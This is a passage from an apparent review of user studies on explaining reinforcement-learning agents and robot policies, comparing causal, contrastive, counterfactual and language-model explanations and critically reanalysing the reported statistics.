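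The tree imitates the policy itself, unlike the action influence model, and it predicted the agent's actions more accurately than that model in all six environments. In Mountain Car, for example, its accuracy was 88.7%, 19 points higher.

The main study had 90 participants and three scenarios built with StarCraft II software. Each participant saw one scenario with no explanation, one with causal explanations and one with distal explanations, and then answered four questions about each scenario. For each question, they chose one of three actions or "I don't know".

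| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy an enemy base | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescue a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Build something together with the participant | 46% | 50% | 81% |

The paper also prints 50% for the causal explanations in the first scenario, but only 53% fits its own test statistic.

The study partly repeats the StarCraft II experiment, because it compares causal explanations with no explanations. Scores were higher with causal explanations in all three scenarios, by 15, 9 and 4 points. Only the 15-point difference was significant (p = 0.019), and only in a test that treated every answer as independent. A test on the participants' scores gave p = 0.056. The results are therefore in the same direction as those of the original experiment but support them only modestly.

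Distal explanations beat no explanation in every scenario. They beat causal explanations significantly only in the building scenario, where participants chose their own next move instead of predicting the agent's. The correct answer was the move that best supported the agent, so an explanation that names the next step in a joint plan comes close to telling people what to do. That is useful for teamwork, but it is weak evidence that people understood the policy better. In the two scenarios where participants did predict the agent's action, the advantage over causal explanations was 7 and 9 points, and neither difference was significant.

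Even the large gap in the building scenario has more than one possible cause, because the distal text added both a threshold and a later action, and no group received only one of them.

### Causal graphs for eight experts

Both of these methods need a researcher to draw the causal graph by hand. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, instead estimate the graph from recorded games. They applied their method to agents trained to play MicroRTS, as follows:

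1. Experts choose which quantities to track. For MicroRTS, these are the numbers of each type of unit on each side.
2. The program replays many games and records how the numbers change.
3. For each pair of quantities, it fits a statistical model that predicts the change in one from the current value of the other, taking the remaining quantities into account.
4. It uses the model to estimate how the change would differ if the supposed cause were one standard deviation above its average instead of at its average.
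5. It draws an arrow if at least 97.5% of these estimates have the same sign.

A global graph shows the arrows for all the games together, while a local graph shows them for a single moment, with a number for each arrow's strength. In one example, a chain runs from the agent's barracks to its ranged units and then to the enemy's heavy units, and the last arrow is negative. The suggested strategy is to build barracks, produce ranged units and use them to destroy the enemy's heavy units.

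The program estimates these effects without changing anything in the game or the policy, so the arrows are causal only if the tracked quantities include everything that influences both the cause and the effect. This is doubtful because the counts leave out the units' positions and damage. Some arrows also depend on the threshold used. The paper interprets a pair of negative arrows between the agent's heavy and ranged units as a trade-off in its production, but both disappear from the global graph when the researchers raise the threshold from a 95% interval to a 99% one.

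Eight people with long experience of strategy games answered multiple-choice questions under two conditions, with different questions in each. They got eight of eight right with a local causal graph and four of eight in the other condition. Chance could easily have produced even this large a difference. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.08. A paired test is more appropriate because each person took part in both conditions. If everyone answered one question in each condition, four people did better with the graph and nobody did worse, which gives a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125.

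The conditions also differed in more than the explanation. Without the causal graph, people could look back through earlier moments of the game and see each feature's SHAP score, but they could not look back when they had the graph. The paper's appendix does not mention the scores when it describes the condition without the graph, so it is not entirely clear what people in that condition saw.

Some questions also closely matched the content of the graphs. One asked which of the agent's units would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units, and someone with a local graph could look for an arrow starting at the enemy's heavy units. A correct answer shows that the person can read the graph, which is useful, but it doesn't show that they can predict the agent without it.

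The experts gave the local graphs average ratings between 4.00 and 4.75 out of 5 for explanation quality and trust. The paper reports no such ratings for the SHAP scores, so the two can't be compared on these measures. Zhang and colleagues call the study exploratory and say they did not design it for statistical comparisons. Its most useful result may be a comment from one expert, who thought the two arrows between heavy and ranged units contradicted each other until the experimenter explained them.

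### Showing what the agent expected

A person who understands a policy should also be able to work out why it failed. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with agents that had learned to make coffee from odd ingredients, such as lava, in a simple two-dimensional world.

The agents had learned a world model, a neural network that predicts how the world will change after an action. The researchers added a reverse world model, which takes a later state and an action and generates an image of the state that probably came before. When a user wanted the agent to take a different action, the world model predicted where that action would have led, and the reverse model worked backwards from there to a state in which the agent would supposedly have chosen it.

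In each of four scenarios, the researchers removed, moved or blocked an object, and the agent failed. The 70 participants watched a video and saw four snapshots of the attempt. For 37 participants, each snapshot came with a generated image of what the agent had expected. Participants named the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a blind guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

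| What the researchers did | With images | Without images |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe did not need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved a necessary object | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked a necessary object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed a necessary object | 84% | 42% |
| All scenarios | 65% | 27% |

The difference was significant in every scenario, and people who saw the images were no slower. They also reported more satisfaction, more trust and less mental effort. The higher trust is a doubtful benefit, because the agent had just failed all four times.

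The explanation is counterfactual in form, showing a world in which the agent would have acted differently, but Singh and colleagues describe no check that the policy would have taken the desired action in the generated state. They had also deliberately trained each agent in one unchanging environment so that it would fail when something moved. The agent therefore "expected" mostly that original environment. Participants could find the cause of a failure by comparing two pictures, and an ordinary photograph of the untouched kitchen might have helped just as much. Testing a third group with such a photograph would have shown whether the reverse model contributed anything more.

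### Naming the source of a reward

*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) explains an agent's action by the rewards and penalties that shaped it. While the agent trains, extra networks learn how strongly each source of reward or penalty influences each part of the environment. If a user asks why the agent did not take another route, the program compares the influences along both routes. It might answer that the lower route passes through a region influenced by dangerous blue obstacles, and that going up seems safer.

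Such an explanation is causal in that it names something that affected what the agent learned, but the method does not test the claim by removing the obstacles and running the agent again. The extra networks' combined outputs correctly predicted the agent's action 72% of the time, and 83% of the time in places where at least one influence was strong.

In the first experiment, 81 people predicted whether an agent would go up or down on its way to a green square. Some of the coloured shapes were dangerous, but nobody told participants which. The experimenters chose the dangerous shapes after each person's first guess, so that the guess was always wrong and everyone had something to learn. Participants then saw the correct answer, with one of three kinds of explanation or none, and made two more predictions.

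| Explanation | Both predictions correct |
|---|---|
| Influence of rewards and penalties | 86% |
| Average expected reward of each route | 67% |
| Heatmap of expected rewards | 63% |
| None | 55% |

Only the difference between the influence explanations and no explanation was significant. With about 20 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only gaps of roughly 40 points, so the 19-point and 23-point advantages over the other explanations may well be real. Even so, they would not show that describing causes helps, because the influence explanation told people which colour was dangerous, while people had to work this out from the numbers and heatmaps. A comparison with a plain warning that blue shapes are dangerous would have been a stricter test.

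Participants' written reasons for their choices fit this reading. Of those who saw influence explanations, 71% referred to the kinds of information that the explanations contained, such as a dangerous object, compared with 28% for average rewards and 21% for heatmaps. People who saw numbers or heatmaps often relied instead on what the agent had done before.

The second experiment used a richer game with several goals, where the influence networks tracked achievements such as collecting wood or building a furnace. Alabdulkarim and colleagues report no human predictions for this game. They compared the networks' combined estimates of future reward with the agent's own and found an average error of 3.13% over nine runs. This supports the accuracy of the networks but does not show whether people could follow explanations involving so many rewards.

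### Contrast without added causes

Many of these explanations answer a "why not?" question, so a benefit could come from the contrast instead of the cause. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) tested contrast separately by explaining the policy of a maze player called Bob in two ways. A complete decision tree gave Bob's action in every case. A contrastive tree gave his action only where it differed from that of another player, Alice, and otherwise stated that Bob did the same as Alice.

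Participants first memorised Alice's policy, which was to move up in the lower half of the maze, move down in the upper half and stay put if blocked. They then predicted Bob's moves while looking at a tree. The researchers generated Bob's policies at random from simple rules instead of training them. Both kinds of tree matched the policy in at least 99% of the states tested, so they were about equally accurate.

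Of the 87 people recruited, 36 failed the practice questions. The remaining 51 each used both kinds of tree at every combination of two sizes, small (four or five endpoints) and large (nine or ten).

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Correct with complete tree | Correct with contrastive tree | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 86% | 80% | No significant difference (p = 0.052) |
| Large | Small | 84% | 92% | No significant difference (p = 0.68) |
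| Small | Large | 83% | 72% | Complete (p = 0.004) |
| Large | Large | 90% | 80% | Complete (p = 0.00007) |

None of the differences in accuracy was significant. The p-value for the last row is a hundred times larger in the paper's text than in its appendix, and only the appendix value fits the test statistic. People also found small complete trees easier to use than contrastive trees of either size. Contrastive trees never had a significant advantage, even when they were much smaller.

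This seems to contradict Miller's conclusion that people want contrastive explanations, but Miller describes someone who had expected a different event. Participants here had just memorised an arbitrary policy, and each reference to Alice gave them an extra step. An engineer who has worked with a robot for a year might benefit much more from a list of what changed in its new software. The experiment tests contrastive presentation well, but it does not test causal content, because both trees gave the conditions for Bob's actions.

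Nashed and colleagues instead varied how a program chose the reasons. Their two studies measured which explanations people preferred, not how well people predicted what an agent would do, so they can't show whether causally selected reasons improve predictions.

### Rivals without a causal model

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, got a clear improvement in prediction without building a causal model. Their agents, a medic and an engineer in a simulated search-and-rescue task, followed hand-written policies. As in the study by Nigro and colleagues, a language model described the path through a decision tree that imitated the agent. If the path tests only for unexplored rooms and not for visible rubble, the text can explain that the engineer is exploring and will clear rubble later.

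In the user study, 29 people predicted an agent's next action, read an explanation and predicted again. The explanations came from four sources: the new method, a language model that saw only examples of the agent's behaviour, a fixed template that stated the decision path, and a human expert.

The odds of a correct prediction were 4.0 times as high with the new method as with no explanation. If people had been right half the time without an explanation, this would raise their accuracy to 80%. The odds were 14 times as high as with the texts based on examples and 18 times as high as with the template. They did not differ significantly between the new method and the human expert's explanations, although 29 people would be too few to rule out a modest gap.

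Everyone predicted without an explanation first, so some of the gain could come from seeing the question a second time. This probably does not explain all of it, because people also saw the question twice with the template and example-based texts, and the odds ratios imply that they did worse with those than with no explanation.

The comparison with the template is especially informative because both texts came from the same decision path. The template listed the conditions, while the language model inferred what the agent was trying to do. This suggests that how a text presents the reasons can matter more than how a program derived them. The label "non-causal" is therefore loose. The paper acknowledges that a decision tree does not explicitly model causality, but a reader who learns that the engineer is exploring still learns a purpose for its actions.

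Participants' opinions were again a poor guide to how well the explanations helped them predict the agent's behavior. They had no significant preference between the new method's texts and the example-based ones, despite the large difference in prediction accuracy. In interviews, some said they accepted explanations that did not fit the agent's strategy because the explanations could have been true of another agent. Participants also could not reliably tell which texts contained invented facts.

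Researchers can also teach a policy through examples, without giving reasons. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* tested this with two simulated robots, each of which followed the best path for a known set of rewards and penalties. All 39 participants watched correct demonstrations and then took practice tests, with feedback on their mistakes. One group only predicted the robot's path. A second group also wrote down the reasons for its predictions, and a third explained and corrected a wrong path before giving its own.

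The results supported none of the study's six hypotheses. The groups did not differ significantly in the number of correct paths, either immediately (p = 0.528) or in a test one day later (p = 0.873). The abstract still claims that wrong examples and written reasons improved people's memory of the policy. This claim is based on a trend in which the two groups with extra tasks improved between the tests and the other group got worse, but the differences in change were not significant either (p = 0.590 for correct paths). Only 30 people returned for the second test, including 12 of the 14 who had only predicted paths but 8 of the 13 who had written down their reasons. Differences in who returned may therefore explain some of the apparent improvement.

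Of the 25 people who gave written reasons, 15 reasoned mainly about the costs and rewards of different squares, and only two mainly copied earlier demonstrations. Those who thought about costs and rewards also predicted better than most of the others. People may look for an agent's purpose even when nobody states it, which would help explain why texts that state a purpose do well. It may also be that people who are better at such puzzles reason this way.

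### Which studies isolate the causal form

| Study | People and design | Explained policy | Comparison | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madumal and colleagues | 120 in four groups | Learned | Causal text against relevant variables and against none | Next action | 68% against 56% and 53%, both significant |
| *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* | 90, each in three conditions | Learned | Distal against causal and against none | Next action, or own next move | Always better than none; better than causal only for own move |
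| Zhang and colleagues (causal graphs) | 8, each in two conditions | Learned | Causal graph against SHAP scores | How the game will develop | 8 of 8 against 4 of 8, not significant |
| Singh and colleagues | 70 in two groups | Learned, deliberately brittle | Images of the expected world against none | Cause of a failure | 65% against 27%, significant |
| Alabdulkarim and colleagues | 81 in four groups | Learned | Reward influences against two displays and against none | Direction of travel | 86% against 55% to 67%, significant only against none |
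| Narayanan and colleagues | 51, each in all conditions | Randomly generated rules | Contrastive against complete trees | Next action and speed | Same accuracy; complete trees often faster |
| Nashed and colleagues | Two studies | Simulated car | Causally selected reasons against rules of thumb | Preference | Prediction not measured |
| Zhang and colleagues (language model) | 29, each tested repeatedly | Hand-written | Text from a decision path against other texts and against none | Next action | Odds 4.0 times those with none, significant |
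| *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* | 39 in three groups | Best path for known rewards | Three kinds of practice | Whole path | No significant difference |

None of these studies fully isolates the effect of the causal form. Madumal and colleagues come closest, but their causal texts also mentioned the agent's goals, and the relevant-variables texts did not. They could have tested for the effect of the goals with a fifth group that received the relevant variable and the goals without any link between them. If that group had also answered 68% of the questions correctly, the goals would account for the causal texts' advantage.

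## Experiments with robots and vehicles

Love and colleagues tested reasons and counterfactual statements on people who had just met a physical robot. Their experiment is the most similar to the StarCraft II study, but the robot followed a hand-written rule and each person answered only one question. The driving studies explained planners' decisions and relied on people's ratings or a language model's predictions. Even fewer experiments have used learned policies on robots, and most of those did not measure whether people could predict the next action.

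### One question in an entrance hall

When someone started using the greeting robot's tablet, the robot stopped greeting people and showed a photograph from the moment of its last decision, with each person in view labeled with a letter. One of the three texts compared earlier, assigned at random, appeared next to the photograph. It gave the decision alone, the decision with a reason, or the decision with a reason and a counterfactual statement.

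People then imagined that someone called Bob had also been there, two metres from the robot and looking at it. They answered what the robot would have done if one fact about Bob, such as his level of engagement, had been different, choosing one of three decisions or "I don't know". A right answer scored 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0, so picking one of the three decisions at random would score −0.33 on average.

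The changed fact was always the kind the explanation had cited. For example, someone who read that the robot had addressed Person A because A was looking at it got a question about Bob's gaze. This gave people a fair chance to use the explanation, but those who had received no explanation could also infer from the question that gaze mattered.

Love and colleagues tested 115 people over 32 hours and excluded 23 who had interacted with the robot more than once.

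| Group | People | Mean score | Standard deviation | Right, wrong, "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 30 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 14, 12, 4 |
| Reason | 31 | 0.23 | 0.89 | 16, 9, 6 |
| Reason and counterfactual | 31 | 0.03 | 0.91 | 13, 12, 6 |

The last column, which is not in the paper, contains the whole numbers that best fit the published means and standard deviations. By these counts, people who got a reason gave only two more right answers and three fewer wrong ones than people who got no explanation.

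Love and colleagues report that giving a reason significantly improved prediction (β = 0.43, p < 0.05) but that adding a counterfactual statement removed the gain. The group given both did significantly worse than the group given only a reason (β = −0.57, F = 6.62) and did not differ significantly from the group given no explanation (β = −0.14, p = 0.43).

The means do not support this. A plain comparison of 0.23 with 0.06 gives t = 0.17/0.23 = 0.7 (p = 0.47), and comparing 0.23 with 0.03 gives t = 0.9 (p = 0.39). The 95% confidence interval for the benefit of giving a reason is about −0.3 to 0.6 points.

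The choice of regression doesn't seem to explain the discrepancy. Love and colleagues call their analysis a logistic regression, but they report F and R² values, which normally come from a linear regression. In a linear regression with group as the only predictor, each coefficient is the difference between two group means. The coefficient should therefore be 0.17 for a reason, not the reported 0.43, and −0.20 for the added statement, not the reported −0.57.

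The coefficients are consistent with each other (0.43 + 0.14 = 0.57) and with the F of 3.37 that the paper reports for all three groups. Differences of that size would give an F of about 3.3, whereas the printed means would give about 0.4. The means and the regression therefore appear to describe different data, and one of them is probably wrong. The individual scores would be enough to determine which. If the regression is right, giving a reason helped a good deal and the extra sentence cancelled the benefit, but if the means are right, there is practically no difference between the three groups.

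A replication would also settle it, but the number of participants needed depends on which figures are correct. For 80% power, it would need about 70 people per group to detect a gap of 0.43 points and about 440 per group to detect a gap of 0.17.

### Why a counterfactual statement might hurt

Love and colleagues suggest that the added statement could have made predictions worse either by giving people too much to take in or by giving them a false idea of what the robot wanted. In one of their examples, the explanation is that the robot addresses Person A because Person C was not very interested in it, and the added statement is that it would have addressed C if C had been very interested. A reader could conclude that the robot preferred to talk to C and settled for A. The robot has no such preference and addresses whoever has the highest score.

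The statement also describes a change to someone in the photograph, while the question is about Bob, so a reader has to work out the general rule behind the example and apply it to him. A reason such as "because they were looking at me" is already closer to a general rule.

Love and colleagues compare their result with one by van der Waa and colleagues (2021), who asked people to predict the output of a system that gives advice. People did not predict significantly better with contrastive rules than with no explanation. This agrees with the finding that the longer text did not help, but it is not evidence that a counterfactual statement makes a good reason worse.

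The type of fact may also matter, though not quite as Love and colleagues had expected. The average score was 0.37 for questions about distance, but −0.04 for gaze, which people could also see, −0.03 for engagement and −0.05 for detection confidence. The model was significant only for gaze, where people who got the counterfactual statement did worse than people who got no explanation. Dividing 92 people among three texts and four kinds of fact leaves fewer than eight per combination, so these figures can at most suggest another experiment.

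The group's later work has so far concentrated on producing explanations. *Causal explanations for robot decisions and beliefs* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2026) describes causal methods for sequences of decisions and for robots with uncertain perception. Love's research poster, *Fostering human-robot mutual understanding by explaining the internal beliefs*, attributes the poor result of the counterfactual statements to the mental effort of reading longer explanations, and lists the question for future user studies.

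### Ratings of a self-driving car's reasons

A self-driving car has to react to other drivers, so its reasons often lie in what someone else is doing. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, developed a method called CEMA to find such reasons. They applied it to a simulated car controlled by a planner, which searches through possible manoeuvres and predicts how other vehicles will respond. The planner is not a learned policy. To explain an action such as a lane change, CEMA does the following:

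1. It rewinds the simulation to a moment before the action.
2. It simulates 100 ways in which the traffic could have developed from there.
3. To find the car's purpose, it compares the average rewards in simulations where the car changed lanes with those in simulations where it did not. The rewards cover things like travel time and collisions.
4. To find causes outside the car, it fits a model that predicts the lane change from what the other vehicles did, and picks the behaviour with the most weight.

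The resulting answer is that the car changed lanes to reach its goal sooner, because the vehicle ahead was slowing down and staying in the lane would have taken longer. CEMA does not need a hand-drawn causal graph, but step 4 relies on correlations within the simulations. If the vehicle ahead always brakes when it is about to turn, the model may assign the weight to either the braking or the upcoming turn.

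To test CEMA's explanations, Gyevnar and colleagues asked 54 people to explain the car's behaviour in their own words. They selected 25 of the best answers for each of four traffic scenes and mixed them with five from CEMA. Another 200 people each watched two scenes and rated ten explanations per scene from 1 to 5 for how well they explained the car's actions. Half of these raters saw CEMA's explanations in bold type.

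CEMA's explanations scored at least as high as the human ones. With bold type, the human explanations averaged 0.16 points lower. The paper reports this difference as not significant (p = 0.21), but a standard error of 0.08 would give a p-value of about 0.05. CEMA's advantage was significantly larger when people could not tell which explanations came from the car.

This is a good result for an automatic method, but it is not evidence that causal explanations are better than other kinds. The people who wrote the human explanations were also asked why the car acted as it did and what influenced it, so both sets were largely causal. The experiment therefore compared a program's causal explanations with people's.

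The raters also disagreed widely. The standard deviation of the scores for a single explanation ranged from 0.80 to 1.33 in the lane-change scene and from 0.86 to 1.53 in a junction scene. Scores spread evenly over all five points would have a standard deviation of 1.41, so the ratings for some explanations were about as scattered as random ones.

The reliability of one person's rating, estimated roughly from the published means and standard deviations, is about 0.15 in the lane-change scene and 0.12 in the junction scene. These figures are the share of the variance that comes from differences between explanations. An average over 26 people, the usual number for one explanation, would have a reliability of about 0.8. The averages can therefore rank the explanations quite well, but they don't predict well what an individual passenger will think.

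Gyevnar and colleagues also report that explanations increased trust. Half the participants answered nine questions about self-driving cars before they saw any explanations, and the other half answered them afterwards. Those who answered afterwards scored 0.11 points higher on average (p < 0.05). However, the analysis appears to treat each person's nine answers as independent. If those answers had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would more than double and the difference would no longer be significant.

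Everyone who saw explanations saw human ones along with CEMA's, so it is unclear whether CEMA's caused the increase. Participants' ratings of how predictable self-driving cars' decisions are changed the most, rising from 3.10 to 3.33, but participants did not have to predict any decisions.

### A language model in place of participants

Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026) did include a prediction test in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, but they gave it to a language model. Their method, AXIS, has another language model query a driving simulator about what would have happened if, for example, one vehicle had stayed in its lane or another had been absent. After up to ten rounds of queries, the model writes an explanation. The cars again followed planners, not learned policies.

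Gyevnár and colleagues had five language models explain ten traffic scenes with access to a simulator. Claude 3.5, an older model, then read each explanation and predicted the car's goal and next action. It also predicted these without an explanation, and with explanations the five models wrote without the simulator. The table averages the results over the five models.

| Explanation | Goal correct | Next action correct |
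|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 53% |
| Written without the simulator | 52% | 53% |
| Written with AXIS | 66% | 57% |

Explanations written without the simulator did not help. AXIS seems to have helped with goals, but had little effect on next actions. The next-action results ranged from a gain of 36 points over the same model without the simulator to a loss of 14. The percentages for each model are consistent with a test of only 22 questions, so each has a standard error of about ten points.

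The comparison also favours AXIS because the models without the simulator had only one attempt. AXIS produced an explanation after every round, and Gyevnár and colleagues reported results for the one that Claude had scored highest for quality and correctness. Choosing the best of several attempts raises the quality scores even if the simulator contributes nothing, and it could also raise prediction accuracy.

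Quality scores and prediction accuracy diverged here too, even though the same model produced both the scores and the predictions. When GPT-4.1 used AXIS, the subjective quality score fell from 2.86 to 2.50 out of 5, while accuracy rose from 59% to 73% for both goals and next actions. DeepSeek-R1's explanations scored 4.00 for correctness but led to only 50% accuracy on both tasks, lower than with no explanation. Gyevnár and colleagues think that the longer explanations, which listed more causes, confused Claude. Love and colleagues suspect something similar about their longer texts, but a language model may well get confused for different reasons than a hurried student.

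Claude also marked explanations down for leaving out exact times and distances, details most passengers would not want. Gyevnár and colleagues call for a study with people. Until someone runs one, AXIS is best seen as a promising way to find causes, though it often failed to find them in scenes where another driver behaved irrationally or a building hid a vehicle.

### Highlighting what a learned policy responds to

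*Immersive Explainability* (de Heuvel, Müller and colleagues, 2025) studied a navigation robot with a learned policy, a neural network that steers the robot around furniture to a goal. The network takes as input the goal's position and 15 distance readings from a lidar, a laser sensor, and outputs a forward speed and a turning speed.

The virtual-reality display draws a white outline around each object, and a thicker outline means that the object matters more to the robot's forward speed. The program calculates the thickness from the gradient of the speed with respect to each reading, which is how much the speed would change if the reading changed slightly. It ignores the gradient's sign and rescales the results so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest 1.

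A gradient has some causal content, because it describes the effect of a small change to one input while the others stay the same. But the display discards much of what a person would need to predict what the robot will do. Ignoring the sign makes an object that slows the robot look the same as one that speeds it up. Rescaling hides whether any object has much effect, so gradients of 0.02, 0.01 and 0 produce the same outlines as 2, 1 and 0. The outlines also leave out turning, which is often what a bystander most wants to know.

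The 24 participants watched the robot drive for three seconds and then ranked five objects by their importance to it. Each person did this for 12 scenes with the outlines, 12 with the lidar beams made visible, 12 with both and 12 with neither. De Heuvel and colleagues compared the rankings with the order given by the gradients, using Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs.

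The outlines raised the average τ from 0.42 to 0.52, a highly significant increase. Five objects form ten pairs, so people ordered about 7.6 pairs correctly, up from about 7.1. The improvement is small, given that people only had to rank the objects by outline thickness to get the right answer. Some differences in thickness were hard to see, and the outlines disappeared a second after the robot stopped.

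Even without a display, people did fairly well, probably because they assumed that close objects in the robot's path mattered most. That assumption would also let them predict much of what a sensible navigation robot does. An explanation of the robot's policy is most useful where the assumption is wrong, so a prediction test should include scenes in which the robot reacts to something unexpected.

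The participants also rated how well they could perceive, understand and predict the robot's behaviour. The average rating was 4.6 out of 7 without any display, 5.5 with the outlines, 5.5 with the lidar beams and 5.6 with both. The beams therefore increased participants' sense of understanding as much as the outlines did, even though the beams had no significant effect on the rankings. Neither display significantly changed answers to the question about trust.

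### Rules read from a driving policy's neurons

Rules in words can convey more about a policy than an outline, as long as they are true. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) extracted such rules from small neural networks, including some that had learned to steer a simulated car from camera images. Their paper, *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation* (also titled *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations*), includes the minimal steering test mentioned earlier.

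For each neuron, the method records the neuron's activity while the car drives, along with quantities such as the car's distance from the lane centre and its heading error. It then fits a decision tree that predicts the activity from these quantities. Each path through the tree becomes a rule that describes a situation. For one neuron, the tree only tests whether the heading error is above 0.05.

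The car's exact position may be unknown on the road, so a second model predicts the rule from the neuron's activity. Wang and colleagues found that the conditions in the predicted rules were true of the car at that moment between 52% and 62% of the time across the six types of driving network. A passenger reading these rules would see a false statement about the car's situation at least a third of the time.

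The rules also describe only when a neuron is active, so a reader would need to know how that neuron affects the steering before using a rule to predict what the car will do. Because the trees are fitted to recorded driving, a rule may include a quantity that merely changes along with the one that affects the network, as the ball did in Pong.

Apart from the small steering test, Wang and colleagues measured interpretability automatically, by counting the rules per neuron and the conditions per rule, because earlier experiments had linked longer rules to slower and less satisfied readers. By these measures, neural circuit policies, a sparse type of network, did best on the pendulum and walking tasks and were close to the best on driving. A further experiment would still have to test whether people can predict the steering of these networks more accurately than that of the others.

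### Explanations that help people correct a robot

A person who understands what a robot has got wrong should be able to teach it better. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, tested this with a real robot arm that carries a mug across a table. The robot learns a reward from human demonstrations and then chooses movements that score well on it. It has to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from a laptop and people.

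Demonstrators often neglect one of these requirements while concentrating on the others. The robot can detect this because a neglected quantity varies more between demonstrations. Suppose the mug tilts by 1, 2 and 1 degrees in three demonstrations, but passes the laptop at 10, 40 and 25 centimetres. The person was probably paying attention to the tilt and not to the laptop. The method compares the spread of each quantity with what is normal for that quantity, and the robot then states that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop.

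This explains a gap in what the robot has learned rather than why it took a particular action, so it is not causal in the sense used for the greeting robot. However, it does direct people to a factor that should change the robot's behaviour.

Twelve people gave new demonstrations under three conditions. The robot either only asked for demonstrations, first showed the participants a movement based on what it had learned so far, or named the requirement it was unsure about. All participants had heard the four requirements beforehand. The researchers chose the neglected requirement, so the robot's statement was always correct.

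The study measured how much the quality of the robot's movements changed after it learned from the new demonstrations, as a share of the range from the worst to the best movements in a test set. Quality rose by 0.021 with the explanation, but fell by 0.018 when the robot only asked and by 0.016 when it first showed a movement. The explanation was significantly better than either alternative (p < 0.001), and the alternatives did not differ significantly from each other.

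Watching the robot make its mistake was no more useful than getting no information. This matters for the design of explanations because a demonstration of the robot's behaviour is often the easiest thing to provide. The gain from explanations was only about 2% of the range, and part of it may come from the learning algorithm, which gave the new demonstrations more weight on a requirement when the robot had named it. Merker and colleagues had no reason to do this in the other conditions, since they did not know what people had been attending to. They also ran the learning with and without this weighting, and report an average improvement only for the explanation condition.

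The experiment had no condition in which the researcher told people to watch the distance to the laptop. That instruction would probably have worked just as well, because people already knew the requirement and only needed a reminder. The result is good evidence that naming the right factor improves teaching. The reward measure does not show whether people also got better at predicting what the robot would do next.

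### What a test with vision-language-action models would need

Researchers could run a stricter test with vision-language-action models, because some of them already fail in ways that people would not expect. For example, the two models that Jiang and colleagues tested usually picked up the original object even when the instruction named another. Someone who expected them to follow the instruction would nearly always have been wrong, so a short, true explanation could greatly improve people's predictions.

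The experiments on these models described earlier changed the instruction, the image or the model's written reasoning, and observed what the model did. To find out whether an explanation helps people, a researcher would have to add participants and give each group a different text about the same trial:

- the model's own written reasoning, which may be false
- a pattern, such as that the robot usually picks up the cup on this table
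- a cause confirmed by intervention, such as that the robot picks up the cup because of how the scene looks and would do so whatever the instruction named.

All the groups would then predict what the robot does with new instructions and in new scenes. When the table is unchanged, the pattern and the cause lead to the same prediction, so those questions could not show any benefit of the causal form. Questions in which the researcher rearranges the table are more informative, because only someone who knows that the scene determines the action has reason to expect a change. It would also be useful to learn whether the group that read the model's own reasoning did worse than a group with no text, since this reasoning is the explanation a robot can most easily provide.
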